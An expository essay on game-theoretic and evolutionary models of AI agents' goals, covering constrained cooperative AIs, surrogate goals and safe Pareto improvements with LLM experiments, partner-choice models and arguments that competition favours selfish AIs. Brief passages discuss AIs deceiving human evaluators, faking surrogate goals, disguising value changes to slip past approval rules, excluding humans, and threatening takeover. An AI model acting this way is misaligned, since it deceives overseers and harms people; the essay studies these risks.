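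Without the constrained AI, a conditional cooperator values cooperating at 6z and defecting at 5z + (1 − z), where z is the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating. It therefore cooperates only if z is at least one half. Selfish users always defect, so cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators.

The constrained AI lowers this threshold because a conditional cooperator with a free AI will cooperate with a partner it knows can't defect. Consider the first user to adopt the constrained AI where everyone would otherwise defect. With a conditional cooperator, the adopter now gets mutual cooperation, worth 6, instead of mutual defection, worth 1. With a selfish partner, it gets 0 instead of 1. If a share x of the population are conditional cooperators, adopting is worthwhile when

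5x > 1 − x

which means when x is above one sixth.

Not every conditional cooperator adopts it. When two of them meet and one already has the constrained AI, they cooperate whichever AI the other has. A user therefore gains from adopting it only when it meets conditional cooperators that have kept the free AI. Adoption rises until this gain equals the loss to selfish partners, when a fraction

1 − (1 − x) / (5x)

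of conditional cooperators use the constrained AI. If x is 0.4, this is 70%.

Selfish users never adopt the constrained AI, because they do better by staying free to defect. If x is 0.4, 28% of all users have the constrained AI. A selfish user gets 5 from each of them and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 2.12. A conditional cooperator with the constrained AI gets 3 from each other conditional cooperator and nothing from selfish users, for an average of 1.2. A conditional cooperator with a free AI averages 1.56. With the bonus included, both kinds of conditional cooperator value their results at 2.4, but the bonus doesn't count towards material payoff.

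Ao and Wu use the indirect evolutionary approach, so the share of conditional cooperators falls as selfish users earn more. The figures below follow from their formulas.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the constrained AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish users' average material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
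| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At one sixth, people stop using the constrained AI. Everyone defects and earns 1, so selection stops. Without the constrained AI, a population that started at 40% would have stayed there, because everyone would have defected and both types would have earned the same. The AI makes cooperation possible at first, but then reduces the number of people who want to cooperate. Populations that start above one half also fall to one sixth, because selfish users earn more there too.

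The process depends on material success determining which preferences people have, which probably happens slowly compared with how quickly AI systems are replaced. While the process lasts, both types can earn more than the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. The model is therefore a better guide to what happens over generations of users than to whether a constrained AI would be useful when it first appears.

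In one of Ao and Wu's three variations, users see their partner's choice of AI only with probability ρ. If ρ is above one third, adoption ends when conditional cooperators fall to 1/(6ρ) of the population. When users see the choice half the time, for example, the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at one third, instead of at one sixth when they always see it. A constraint that partners often miss attracts fewer users, so it erodes cooperative preferences less.

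In another variation, the constraint sometimes fails and leaves the user free to defect. Rare failures make the constrained AI more attractive, because partners still trust it and its user occasionally escapes exploitation. If the constraint fails one time in five, adoption continues until conditional cooperators make up one seventh of the population, so cooperative preferences erode further than under a perfect constraint.

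Finally, users may refuse to deal with a partner after seeing the partner's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish users, chooses the constrained AI and refuses anyone with a free one. All users then earn 3, and selection against conditional cooperators ends. But in other equilibria, selfish users still earn more than conditional cooperators. If each side earns 0.5 after a refusal, some of these equilibria exist even when conditional cooperators make up only a twelfth of the population. Conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish users in any equilibrium. Unlike in models of partner choice, users here can't look for another partner after refusing one.

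### Where the selection goes

The constrained AI exposes its users to exploitation because it cooperates with everyone. Suppose that, like Tennenholtz's program, it cooperated only with its own kind and defected against the rest. Selfish users would then want it too, because they could get 3 from other adopters and only 1 without it. If everyone adopted it, everyone would earn 3, and selection would favour neither type of user. Such a commitment can fully replace a change of goals if partners care only about conduct and can verify the commitment. It wouldn't satisfy the kidnapper who demanded that its captive value ecosystems, because the kidnapper was rewarding the goal itself.

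If verification takes resources, selection can act on whether agents verify. *Evolution of mindsight* (Rtischev, 2012) models leaders, who move first, and responders, who react to them. Responders can spend resources to make their way of deciding visible, and leaders can spend resources to look. A responder does best by committing to a rule if it is visible, and otherwise by choosing whatever gives the highest payoff at the moment. If every responder visibly followed the same rule, leaders could rely on it without looking. Once leaders stopped looking, responders would gain nothing by being visible, and hidden responders would have no reason to keep the rule.

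The only evolutionarily stable state in Rtischev's model has hidden responders who follow no rules and leaders who don't check for any. Rule-following can also persist in cycles, in which the numbers of visible responders and attentive leaders rise and fall. A supplier that wanted buyers to stay bound would have to keep inspecting them even after years without a leak. The rules that survive can also be harsh. In the ultimatum game, the best rule for a visible responder is to refuse anything less than almost the whole sum.

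Selection can also still act on the aims behind a commitment. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs to play against each other. The best model they tested could tell from the code alone, with 88% accuracy, whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent for ten rounds. They then told agents either to maximise their payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to deceive where it helped. The agents could read the program their opponent had written for the previous round.

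Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the resulting payoffs to calculate which agents would spread. In a game where agents collect coins at each other's expense, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive agents. This evidence comes from one model and two games, but in both games the agents' instructions affected which agents spread, even though the agents could read one another's code.

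## The case for a limited change of goals made on purpose

In the earlier cases, agents mostly changed their goals to win something from a partner. An owner might also change an agent's goals to protect what the owner already has. Suppose a rival demands a contract that the manufacturer's buying agent holds, and threatens to pay for an advertising campaign against the manufacturer if the agent refuses.

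Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) proposes giving such an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody dies if he carries out the threat. Caspar Oesterheld had suggested the idea in unpublished work a year earlier, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

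### How the threat loses its harm

Here is the rival's threat with invented numbers. Handing over the contract costs the manufacturer 30 and brings the rival 30. The campaign would cost the rival 10 and the manufacturer 100. The agent can't tell how serious the rival is, and gives in 60% of the time. When it refuses, the rival runs the campaign half the time, perhaps to protect its reputation. On average,

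manufacturer's loss: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 38

rival's gain: 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 16

Now the manufacturer changes its agent's goals so that the agent minds the rival burning 10 of the rival's own money as much as it minds the campaign. The rival can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent has the same reasons to give in, so it still gives in 60% of the time. When it refuses, the rival burns the money half the time, which costs the manufacturer nothing. The manufacturer's average loss falls from 38 to 18, and the rival still gains 16.

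By design, the manufacturer still loses contracts to extortion. If the agent reasoned that burnt money hurts nobody and always refused, the rival would lose 5 on average by threatening to burn money, so it would go back to threatening the campaign. Even if the agent gave in half the time, the rival would average only 12.5 from the harmless threat. If the agent gave in 70% of the time, the rival would average 19.5, and extortion would become more attractive than before. The agent therefore has to give in about as often as it used to, which Baumann calls being threatener-neutral.

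This also means the rival has no reason to object. By contrast, an agent that visibly hated giving in, as in Miller and colleagues' discussion of blackmail, would leave blackmailers worse off, and they might punish it to discourage others from making the same change. Baumann points out that they would do this by harming the agent's original goals, since only a threat to those goals could deter the agent before it changed.

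If both threats cost the same, the rival has no reason to prefer either and might still choose the campaign. The manufacturer can give it a reason to choose the harmless threat by making that threat slightly cheaper. If the rival has to burn only 9, it averages 16.2. The agent could instead give in less often to threats of a campaign, but this would backfire if a rival hadn't noticed the surrogate goal.

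The extra goal also must not interfere with the agent's ordinary work. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur, so Alice can ignore them unless someone threatens to make one. But an extortionist who wants a stronger threat might also threaten her life. Baumann therefore suggests a goal with no upper limit, such as minding bigger spheres more, so that the extortionist has reason to threaten to make a bigger sphere instead.

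The change is worth 20 per threat by the manufacturer's original goals. An agent that scores the future by its present goals, like the one in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, would therefore choose the change for itself. The manufacturer keeps its old goals and adds a new one to protect them. It gives up much less than the paperclip maximiser that gave half its concern to thumbtacks, because the new goal affects the manufacturer's choices only when someone threatens it.

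### Changes that leave nobody worse off

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned the idea into a general theory. In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can send an army or only its leader, and each can demand the desert or leave it to the other. A country that sends no army risks invasion if the other sends one, so both will send armies. Each country's parliament lets a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert.

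The parliaments can do better by giving their commissions new instructions not to send an army and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as a war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise a country could gain by arming. The countries' actual payoffs are below, with the first country's listed first.

| What the commissions choose | Usual instructions | New instructions |
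|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions still rank a clash at −3 each, so they face the same problem as before and should make the same choices. War is the only outcome that changes. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions will demand it, because neither country does worse in any row of the table.

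Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. Let Π(G) be the outcome that the delegates reach in game G, and uᵢ the payoff to player i. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i, with certainty

The proof for the desert makes two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an action if another would be better whatever the other side does, and removing such worse actions doesn't affect their play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

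Ordinary compromises are harder to reach. If each country is sure that the other will back down, each expects to get 2, and no division of the desert gives both of them 2. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) makes this point about the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Two players this optimistic would reject every compromise, but neither expects to lose anything by accepting a safe Pareto improvement.

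Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) defines these improvements as changes in how agents bargain that make all parties better off, whatever their original strategies. The manufacturer's surrogate goal fits this definition if the rival threatens to burn money whenever that is cheaper than the campaign. The manufacturer avoids the campaign, the rival saves a little money, and neither has much reason to change its demands. In the desert example, both commissions in effect have a surrogate goal, because both object to a harmless clash as much as to a war.

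Other safe Pareto improvements don't change an AI's goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each can keep its demand but add a clause that applies only if the other has a similar one. Under these clauses, if the talks fail, both will try to take over without using the device. The Center calls this renegotiation.

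Sauerberg and Oesterheld use binding agreements that turn symbolic moves into real actions and payments. In their version of Chicken, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve". If both write "dare", each loses 2 instead of the 9 they would have lost in a crash. If only one writes "dare", that player still gets 5 and the other gets 3 instead of 1. If both write "swerve", each gets 4 instead of 3. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have no reason to play differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common.

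### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model has to decide whether to give in.

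The models needed careful instructions for the test to be informative. Some never gave in to any threat, so even without a surrogate goal they would have treated threats to burn money like other threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that made the models' responses to real threats more varied and told them not to give in to pointless ones.

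They then compared several ways of making a model treat burning money as a real harm. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. They trained GPT-3.5 to respond to threats to burn money with the answers that it or GPT-4 had given to ordinary threats.

The third approach was scaffolding, in which a program calls the model several times in separate conversations. In the first, the model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one in the second conversation. In the third, it responds to the rewritten text without seeing the original threat, so it can't reason that burnt money harms nobody. A fourth approach added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

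Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each threat. They compared how often a changed model gave in to threats to burn money with how often the original model gave in to ordinary threats, then averaged the squared differences. An average of 0.001 would mean a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with scaffolding a close second, while the simple prompt did much worse with every model. However, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that scaffolding produced usable results in only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

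A surrogate goal could also make a model waste effort saving money from fires when nobody is threatening anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 1,216 more scenarios. Scaffolding changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models wrote out their reasoning and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, mostly because it refused more questions, but didn't lower GPT-4's scores.

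Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding because its side effects are small. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The advantage of scaffolding may last longer, because an agent that correctly finds no threat to burn money responds as it otherwise would.

It is also unclear whether scaffolding gives the agent a new goal at all. The model that makes the final decision keeps its original goals, while the program around it makes the whole system act as if it objected to money being burned. This is enough to deflect threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent doesn't need to change its preferences broadly, as long as it concedes to the harmless threat as often as to an equally credible harmful one.

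The experiment had no real threatener, so it tested whether an agent would concede as before, but not whether a rival would believe that it would and switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer negative advertisements with positive ones. It is unclear what the matching response to burnt money would be.

### What could go wrong

The rival may know things about its costs that the manufacturer doesn't, such as whether a campaign would win it new customers or whether burning money would anger its shareholders. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who privately knows the cost of carrying out each threat and chooses the one with the lower cost. In one example, the two costs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmless threat's cost is lower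 by μ on average. The threatener chooses the harmless threat with probability Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Raising μ deflects more threats, but it also strengthens the threatener's bargaining position, because carrying out a threat then takes fewer resources. If threats are fully credible, the target in Baumann's model concedes an extra amount equal to half of what the threatener saves on average. The figures below follow from Baumann's formulas.

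| Average cost advantage of the harmless threat (μ) | Threats deflected | Extra amount conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Suppose the threatener has a one in ten chance of carrying out a threat that would cause the target a loss of 100. Raising μ from 0 to 2 then prevents an average loss of 4.2 but adds 0.74 in concessions. If the threat would cause a loss of only 10, the same change prevents an average loss of 0.42, which is less than the extra concessions. Surrogate goals therefore make most sense against threats that would be disastrous if carried out.

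Rivals also have to believe the surrogate goal is real, and owners have a strong reason to fake it. In the example, the manufacturer loses 18 per threat with a real surrogate goal, but would lose nothing if its agent only pretended to mind burnt money and always refused. Even if carrying out the harmless threat cost the rival nothing, the rival would still prefer the campaign unless it thought the chance of a fake was below one in nine.

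Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that other agents can learn little about whether a surrogate goal is real by watching how the agent behaves, because a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't affect what the agent normally does. The agent could spend resources on the goal to prove that it is real, but this would defeat part of the purpose. Baumann hopes that developers can build AI systems whose goals are open to inspection, which brings back the earlier problem of agents that prepare for inspections. If a rival doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, it will threaten the campaign, the agent will respond as it always did, and the manufacturer will lose 38, no more than it would have lost without the surrogate goal.

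A more serious difficulty is that the owner can make decisions outside the arrangement. Once the manufacturer knows that refusing threats is safe, it may choose a tougher agent. If the new agent gives in only 20% of the time, the manufacturer's average loss falls to 6 and the rival's gain to 2. This can happen without anyone planning it, because owners may keep the agents that lose least, and these will be the tough ones. A rival that expects this may insist on threatening the campaign. The owner of the tougher agent would then lose 46 on average, more than it lost before it had a surrogate goal.

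The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might reassure the other side. The first is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. The second is that these are the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% of a disputed resource from everyone meets the first condition, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50% when expecting a real conflict. The Center hasn't settled whether partners would need the second condition.

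An owner could meet both conditions more easily by adding the surrogate goal first and leaving later bargaining decisions to the agent. The agent would then mind burnt money as much as a campaign, so it would have no reason to bargain harder. The order matters because an owner who fixes the agent's demands first has nothing to fear from the harmless threat, and so has a reason to make those demands tougher.

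Other early commitments could rule out surrogate goals. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and expects this to add very little risk. The exception would need precise wording, though, since an AI with bad goals could pass off some other change as a surrogate goal.

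Even willing parties may disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each agent prefers to take part and ends up no worse off than if it had conceded everything. According to the Center, the proof assumes that agents commit at the same time, that they don't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against them, and that they can check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. The Center is still studying how far it can relax these assumptions. It expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments will prevent some from doing so.

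Some critics argue that an agent that reasons well wouldn't need a surrogate goal, or wouldn't keep one. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that once Alice really minds platinum spheres, she has reason to protect herself from threats to make them, so she might delete the new goal or add another surrogate goal to shield it. Baumann replies that she could also come to care about keeping her goals as they are. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which chooses the best overall policy instead of the best act at each moment, could take these threats seriously without changing its goals, because doing so is the best policy for its original goals.

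A bolder version of this argument, that nobody bothers to threaten a sound reasoner because it never gives in, holds only for rivals who know about that policy before they commit themselves. Suppose that one rival in ten misjudges the agent, commits to a threat, and carries it out half the time. An agent that never gives in then loses an average of 5 per rival if the rivals threaten a campaign, and nothing if they threaten to burn money. It would therefore still gain from a surrogate goal, even though it would refuse both kinds of threat.

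## Disagreement over which goals partners reward

Partners gave more to visibly tough responders in the ultimatum game and rewarded agents that returned cooperation in the buyer's game. An agent that wanted better treatment would need to know which way to change, and economists' models differ on this. Partners reward cooperation in some models and toughness in others, and in some they can end up rewarding almost any goal. Much of the difference comes from different assumptions about how agents come to deal with one another.

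### When agents choose their partners

Most models of evolving preferences pair agents at random. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, the economists Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu instead let every agent look for a better partner. In the basic version, agents can see one another's preferences. Partners agree on what each will do, and may flip a coin to decide who takes which role. Nobody enforces the agreement, so it must be one neither partner wants to break. The population settles when no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners for each other.

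Wang and Wu then compare material payoffs. A preference wins if its holders earn at least as much on average as holders of any rival preference, no matter how common that rival is.

Altruists like the buyer that valued its partner's payoff at 0.8 times its own died out when pairs formed at random, but they survive when agents can choose their partners. An altruist would rather cooperate with another altruist than stay with a partner that exploits it, so the altruists pair up and earn 3 each. The selfish agents are left with one another and earn 1 each.

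Generosity is riskier when the best joint result is unequal. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, two partners get the highest total, 10, if one takes a role worth 8 and the other takes a role worth 2. If both try for the better role, each gets 3.

A selfish agent tries for the better role whatever its partner does, so nobody can make it settle for a payoff of 2. But two selfish agents get only 3 each. They would average 5 if they flipped a coin for the better role and kept to the result, but the loser would break the agreement to get 3 instead of 2.

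An agent that cares only about the pair's total has the opposite weakness. It would accept the result of the coin toss, but it would also accept the worse role every time, because the total is 10 either way. A partner can always take the 8 for itself, and the generous agent has no reason to leave.

Wang and Wu find two kinds of preference that avoid both problems, and prove that each wins in any symmetric two-player game with a finite number of actions. They call the first "morally constrained selfish". Such an agent wants as much as it can get for itself, but only from outcomes that give the pair the highest possible total. It values all other outcomes at zero. Two such agents flip a coin and stick to the result. An agent that kept getting 2 would leave its partner for another of its own kind, with which it could expect 5. No pair can make more than 10, so if these agents average at least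 5, no rival can average more.

Agents of the second kind are "parochial efficient". They want the highest total for the pair, but only if their partner has the same preference. They place no value on dealing with anyone else, and they pair up with each other. Even if one takes the 8 and leaves its partner the 2, the two average 5, so the preference does as well as any other.

A fixed degree of concern for one's partner is less reliable. For any weight between 0 and 1, including the altruist's 0.8, Wang and Wu show how to construct a game in which agents with that weight fall behind a rival.

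When agents can't see one another's preferences, only the parochial kind is still sure to win. Agents now see labels that may reveal something about a partner's preferences but needn't settle the matter. Take a game in which the better role pays 4 and the worse one pays 2, and a morally constrained agent that is stuck with the worse role. It would like to leave for one of its own kind and flip a coin, which would bring it 3 on average. But the new partner may be an impostor that takes the better role whatever the coin says. The agent then gets 2 half the time. The rest of the time both take the better role, which the agent values at zero. If the new partner is genuine with probability q, leaving is worth

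3q + (1 − q)

This exceeds 2 only if q is above one half. A parochial agent in the same position places no value on its current partner, so any chance of finding a partner of its own kind is worth taking.

Partner choice can also support concern for agents of a different kind. In another of Wang and Wu's examples, a population playing a Prisoner's Dilemma contains two equally common types, and each cares about its partner only if the partner belongs to the other type. Members of each type pair with members of the other and cooperate. If one type becomes more common, its surplus members have to pair with each other, so they defect and earn less. Buyers and suppliers would follow a similar pattern if each group cared only about the other.

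All of this assumes that any two agents who would gain by pairing up can find each other without effort. That is nearly true for a supplier with hundreds of possible buyers, but not for one with a single possible buyer.

### When like meets like

Agents may also be matched with others like themselves without choosing to. In Alger and Weibull's 2013 model, this can happen even though nobody can pick a partner or see anyone's preferences. The index of assortativity, σ, is the chance that an agent with newly introduced preferences meets another agent with the same preferences when such agents are very rare. It is 0 if pairs form at random. It is one half between siblings if children take their values from one parent or the other with equal probability. Alger and Weibull also imagine a teacher who changes the business ethics of 40 students in a class of 100. If graduates go into business with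 a classmate half the time, the index is about 0.2.

The preferences that do best in this model have the form

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

where x is the agent's own strategy, y is its partner's, and π is material payoff. The first part is what the agent actually gets. The second is what it would get if its partner acted the same way. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality.

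Alger and Weibull prove that selection favours a κ equal to σ. A rare newcomer that plays x among residents who play y meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average material payoff is (1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x). Residents with κ = σ already maximise this same formula, so a newcomer that does anything else earns less.

In the buyer's game, an agent facing a cooperator values cooperation at 3, whatever its κ. It values defection at

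(1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1 = 5 − 4κ

so it cooperates if κ is at least one half. The same expression gave the average payoff of a mimic that partners detect with probability d. In both cases a defector sometimes meets defection instead of cooperation, either because its partner has caught it or because its partner is a defector too.

Facing a defector, the agent values cooperation at 3κ and defection at 1, so it cooperates if κ is at least 1/3. An agent with a κ between 1/3 and 1/2 would want to do the opposite of whatever its partner did. Alger and Weibull avoid this by letting agents randomise. With the buyer's payoffs, agents then always defect if κ is at most 1/4, always cooperate if it is at least 2/3, and cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ) in between. Siblings, with an index of 1/2, would cooperate two thirds of the time and earn about 2.56 on average. Agents that met their own kind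 only one time in five would always defect.

Agents with these preferences do well because they tend to meet each other, but their partners don't necessarily like them. Alger and Weibull give an example that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. Two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who picks A gets 2 and the one who picks B gets 1. In one country everyone picks A, so the natives earn nothing from one another. A selfish visitor picks B to get 1, which gives the native 2. A fully moral visitor asks which strategy would work best if both players used it, and so picks A or B with equal probability. This gives the native only 1 on average, so the natives would rather meet the selfish visitor.

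The right degree of morality also varies between relationships. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in a market where people mostly meet strangers. If everyone can see who belongs to which group, morality may survive inside groups and disappear between them. Under the model, a buyer therefore has little reason to care about suppliers, unless buyers and suppliers are likely to have picked up new preferences from the same source.

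### Rewards that are only a convention

Dekel and colleagues found that when goals are visible, only efficient outcomes can last. In their model, agents care about what the players do but not about their partner's preferences. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, change only this assumption and let an agent's preferences also depend on its partner's. They call an agent "discriminating" if it treats partners with different preferences differently in the same situation. The kidnapper who rewarded its captive for valuing ecosystems was discriminating in this sense, because the captive could not have earned the reward just by acting like a conservationist.

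With discriminating agents, wasteful behaviour can last. Imagine residents who, in the buyer's game, would each rather do the opposite of what a partner of their own kind does. They end up cooperating at random half the time, and average 2.25. They also want agents of any other kind to earn as little as possible. Newcomers now arrive who cooperate fully with one another. In Dekel and colleagues' model they could take over, because the residents might go on treating them like anyone else. Here the residents recognise them and defect, so the newcomers get at most 1 from each resident. If the newcomers defect too and make up a share ε of the population, the averages are

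newcomers: (1 − ε) + 3ε = 1 + 2ε

residents: 2.25(1 − ε) + ε = 2.25 − 1.25ε

The newcomers earn less as long as they make up less than about 38% of the population.

Herold and Kuzmics prove that almost any symmetric outcome can last in this way. It only has to give each player more than the guaranteed minimum, which is the most a player can be sure of getting whatever the other does. In the buyer's game the minimum is 1. Even residents who cooperated with each other only one time in ten would average 1.29, so they could keep newcomers out. This form of stability is demanding, because a small group of newcomers with any other preferences must earn strictly less than the residents in every equilibrium the mixed population might reach.

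Agents that treat all types alike are less secure. Suppose everyone in the buyer's game cooperates and earns 3. Some newcomers behave the same way, except that they would cooperate with a third type, which doesn't exist yet, even if it defected against them. They also earn 3, so they can become common by chance. If the third type then appears, it can defect against them and get 5 from each. Herold and Kuzmics find that in games like this one, preferences that ignore a partner's type are stable only in a weak sense.

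The goal that discriminating partners reward may therefore be a convention. If every agent in a market collected stamps and cooperated only with other stamp collectors, the cost-cutting buyer would get 1 by keeping its goal and 3 by becoming a stamp collector, although stamps have nothing to do with making or buying parts. The buyer had no reason to make this change when it considered the change on its own. Herold and Kuzmics suggest that separate societies could settle into very different ways of playing the same game.

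These conventions work only if agents can see one another's types almost perfectly. With little or no visibility, mutual defection is again the only outcome that can last in the buyer's game. The requirement is somewhat easier to meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in other games, because defecting keeps any stranger's payoff low, whatever the stranger wants. Agents therefore need only recognise that a stranger isn't one of them.

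### What decides the direction

The models differ in how agents meet and in which preferences they can have.

| Model | How agents meet | Preferences allowed | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms with visible bonuses | At random | A bonus on one's own output | Toughness that leaves both firms worse off |
| Dekel and colleagues, visible goals | At random | Any preference about what the players do | Only efficient outcomes |
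| Herold and Kuzmics | At random | Preferences that may also depend on the partner's type | Almost any symmetric outcome above the guaranteed minimum |
| Wang and Wu | By choice | Preferences that may also depend on the partner's type | Efficient outcomes |
| Alger and Weibull, hidden goals | Like may tend to meet like | Any preference about what the players do | Partly moral behaviour if like meets like often enough |

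A wider range of preferences doesn't always lead to more cooperation. Agents that can have any preference about what the players do can escape the two firms' trap. But if their preferences can also depend on the partner's type, many wasteful outcomes become stable again, because residents can punish newcomers.

When agents can leave their partners, those partners lose much of this power to punish. Herold and Kuzmics' newcomers do badly because they must deal with hostile residents. If they could deal only with one another, they would earn 3 while the residents earned 2.25, and the wasteful convention would collapse. The stamp collectors' convention could survive, because the collectors already earn 3 from each other and no newcomer could average more. Partner choice can therefore rule out conventions that waste resources, but it doesn't prevent partners from rewarding an arbitrary goal.

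Refusing a partner is less useful to an agent that has nobody else to deal with. In Ao and Wu's model, where users can refuse a match but can't find another, cooperative preferences persist in some equilibria and decline in others.

### Does competition favour selfish AIs?

The economists' models concern agents that need each other. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that advanced AIs would eventually stop needing people, and that competition would then favour selfish AIs. He called an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this.

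His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because AI systems vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. For example, a company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its own never to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will sometimes do better. If competition is fierce enough, other companies have to copy the rival or lose business.

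Hendrycks argued that the forces that make people and animals cooperate might not protect humans from AIs. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and he expected people to have little to offer AIs far more capable than themselves. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives, would lead AIs to favour one another. Competition between groups would do the same if groups of only AIs did better than groups that included people. AIs might therefore cooperate well among themselves and leave humans out, much as Wang and Wu's parochial agents ignore everyone outside their own type.

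He also thought that AIs able to edit their own values would come to care mainly about spreading, because those that cared about anything else would lose out. This is close to Miller and colleagues' prediction for hyper-competitive environments and is open to the same objections.

Later work mostly accepts that selection will act on AI systems, but disputes what its effects will be. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* agrees that natural selection promotes selfishness, but argues that a desire for power is typical of organisms that evolved by competing for resources. An AI can reason like a human without sharing that history, and so without wanting power. This is a fair point about how AI systems begin, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks, who was describing what later competition would do to them.

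*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors, while humans decide which successors get computing resources and so determine what counts as success. Harris shows that reproductive success need not rise over time, since an AI may design worse successors. But it approaches the highest level within reach if success has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies. If fooling human evaluators adds to an AI's success, selection favours deception along with real ability. Harris suggests that basing rewards on performance in objective tasks rather than on human judgement could reduce this danger.

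Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe conditions under which selection favours AIs that help people, even though helping takes resources the AIs could use to spread. AIs of the same family share software and infrastructure, so they may all fail together. If people then restore the AIs that helped them, helping works as insurance against such a failure, and this can be enough for selection to favour it. Making people better off in general isn't enough, because rival AIs share the benefit.

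Here is a simple version with invented numbers. In a normal year, AIs that serve only themselves double in number, while those that help people grow by half. One year in ten, a shared failure shuts down the whole family, and people restart only the helpful ones. If a share f of the family is helpful, the family grows by a factor of 2 − 0.5f in a normal year and shrinks to a fraction f of its size in a bad one. Its long-run growth rate is

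0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln f

which is highest when f is 40%. A family with no helpful members would disappear at the first failure.

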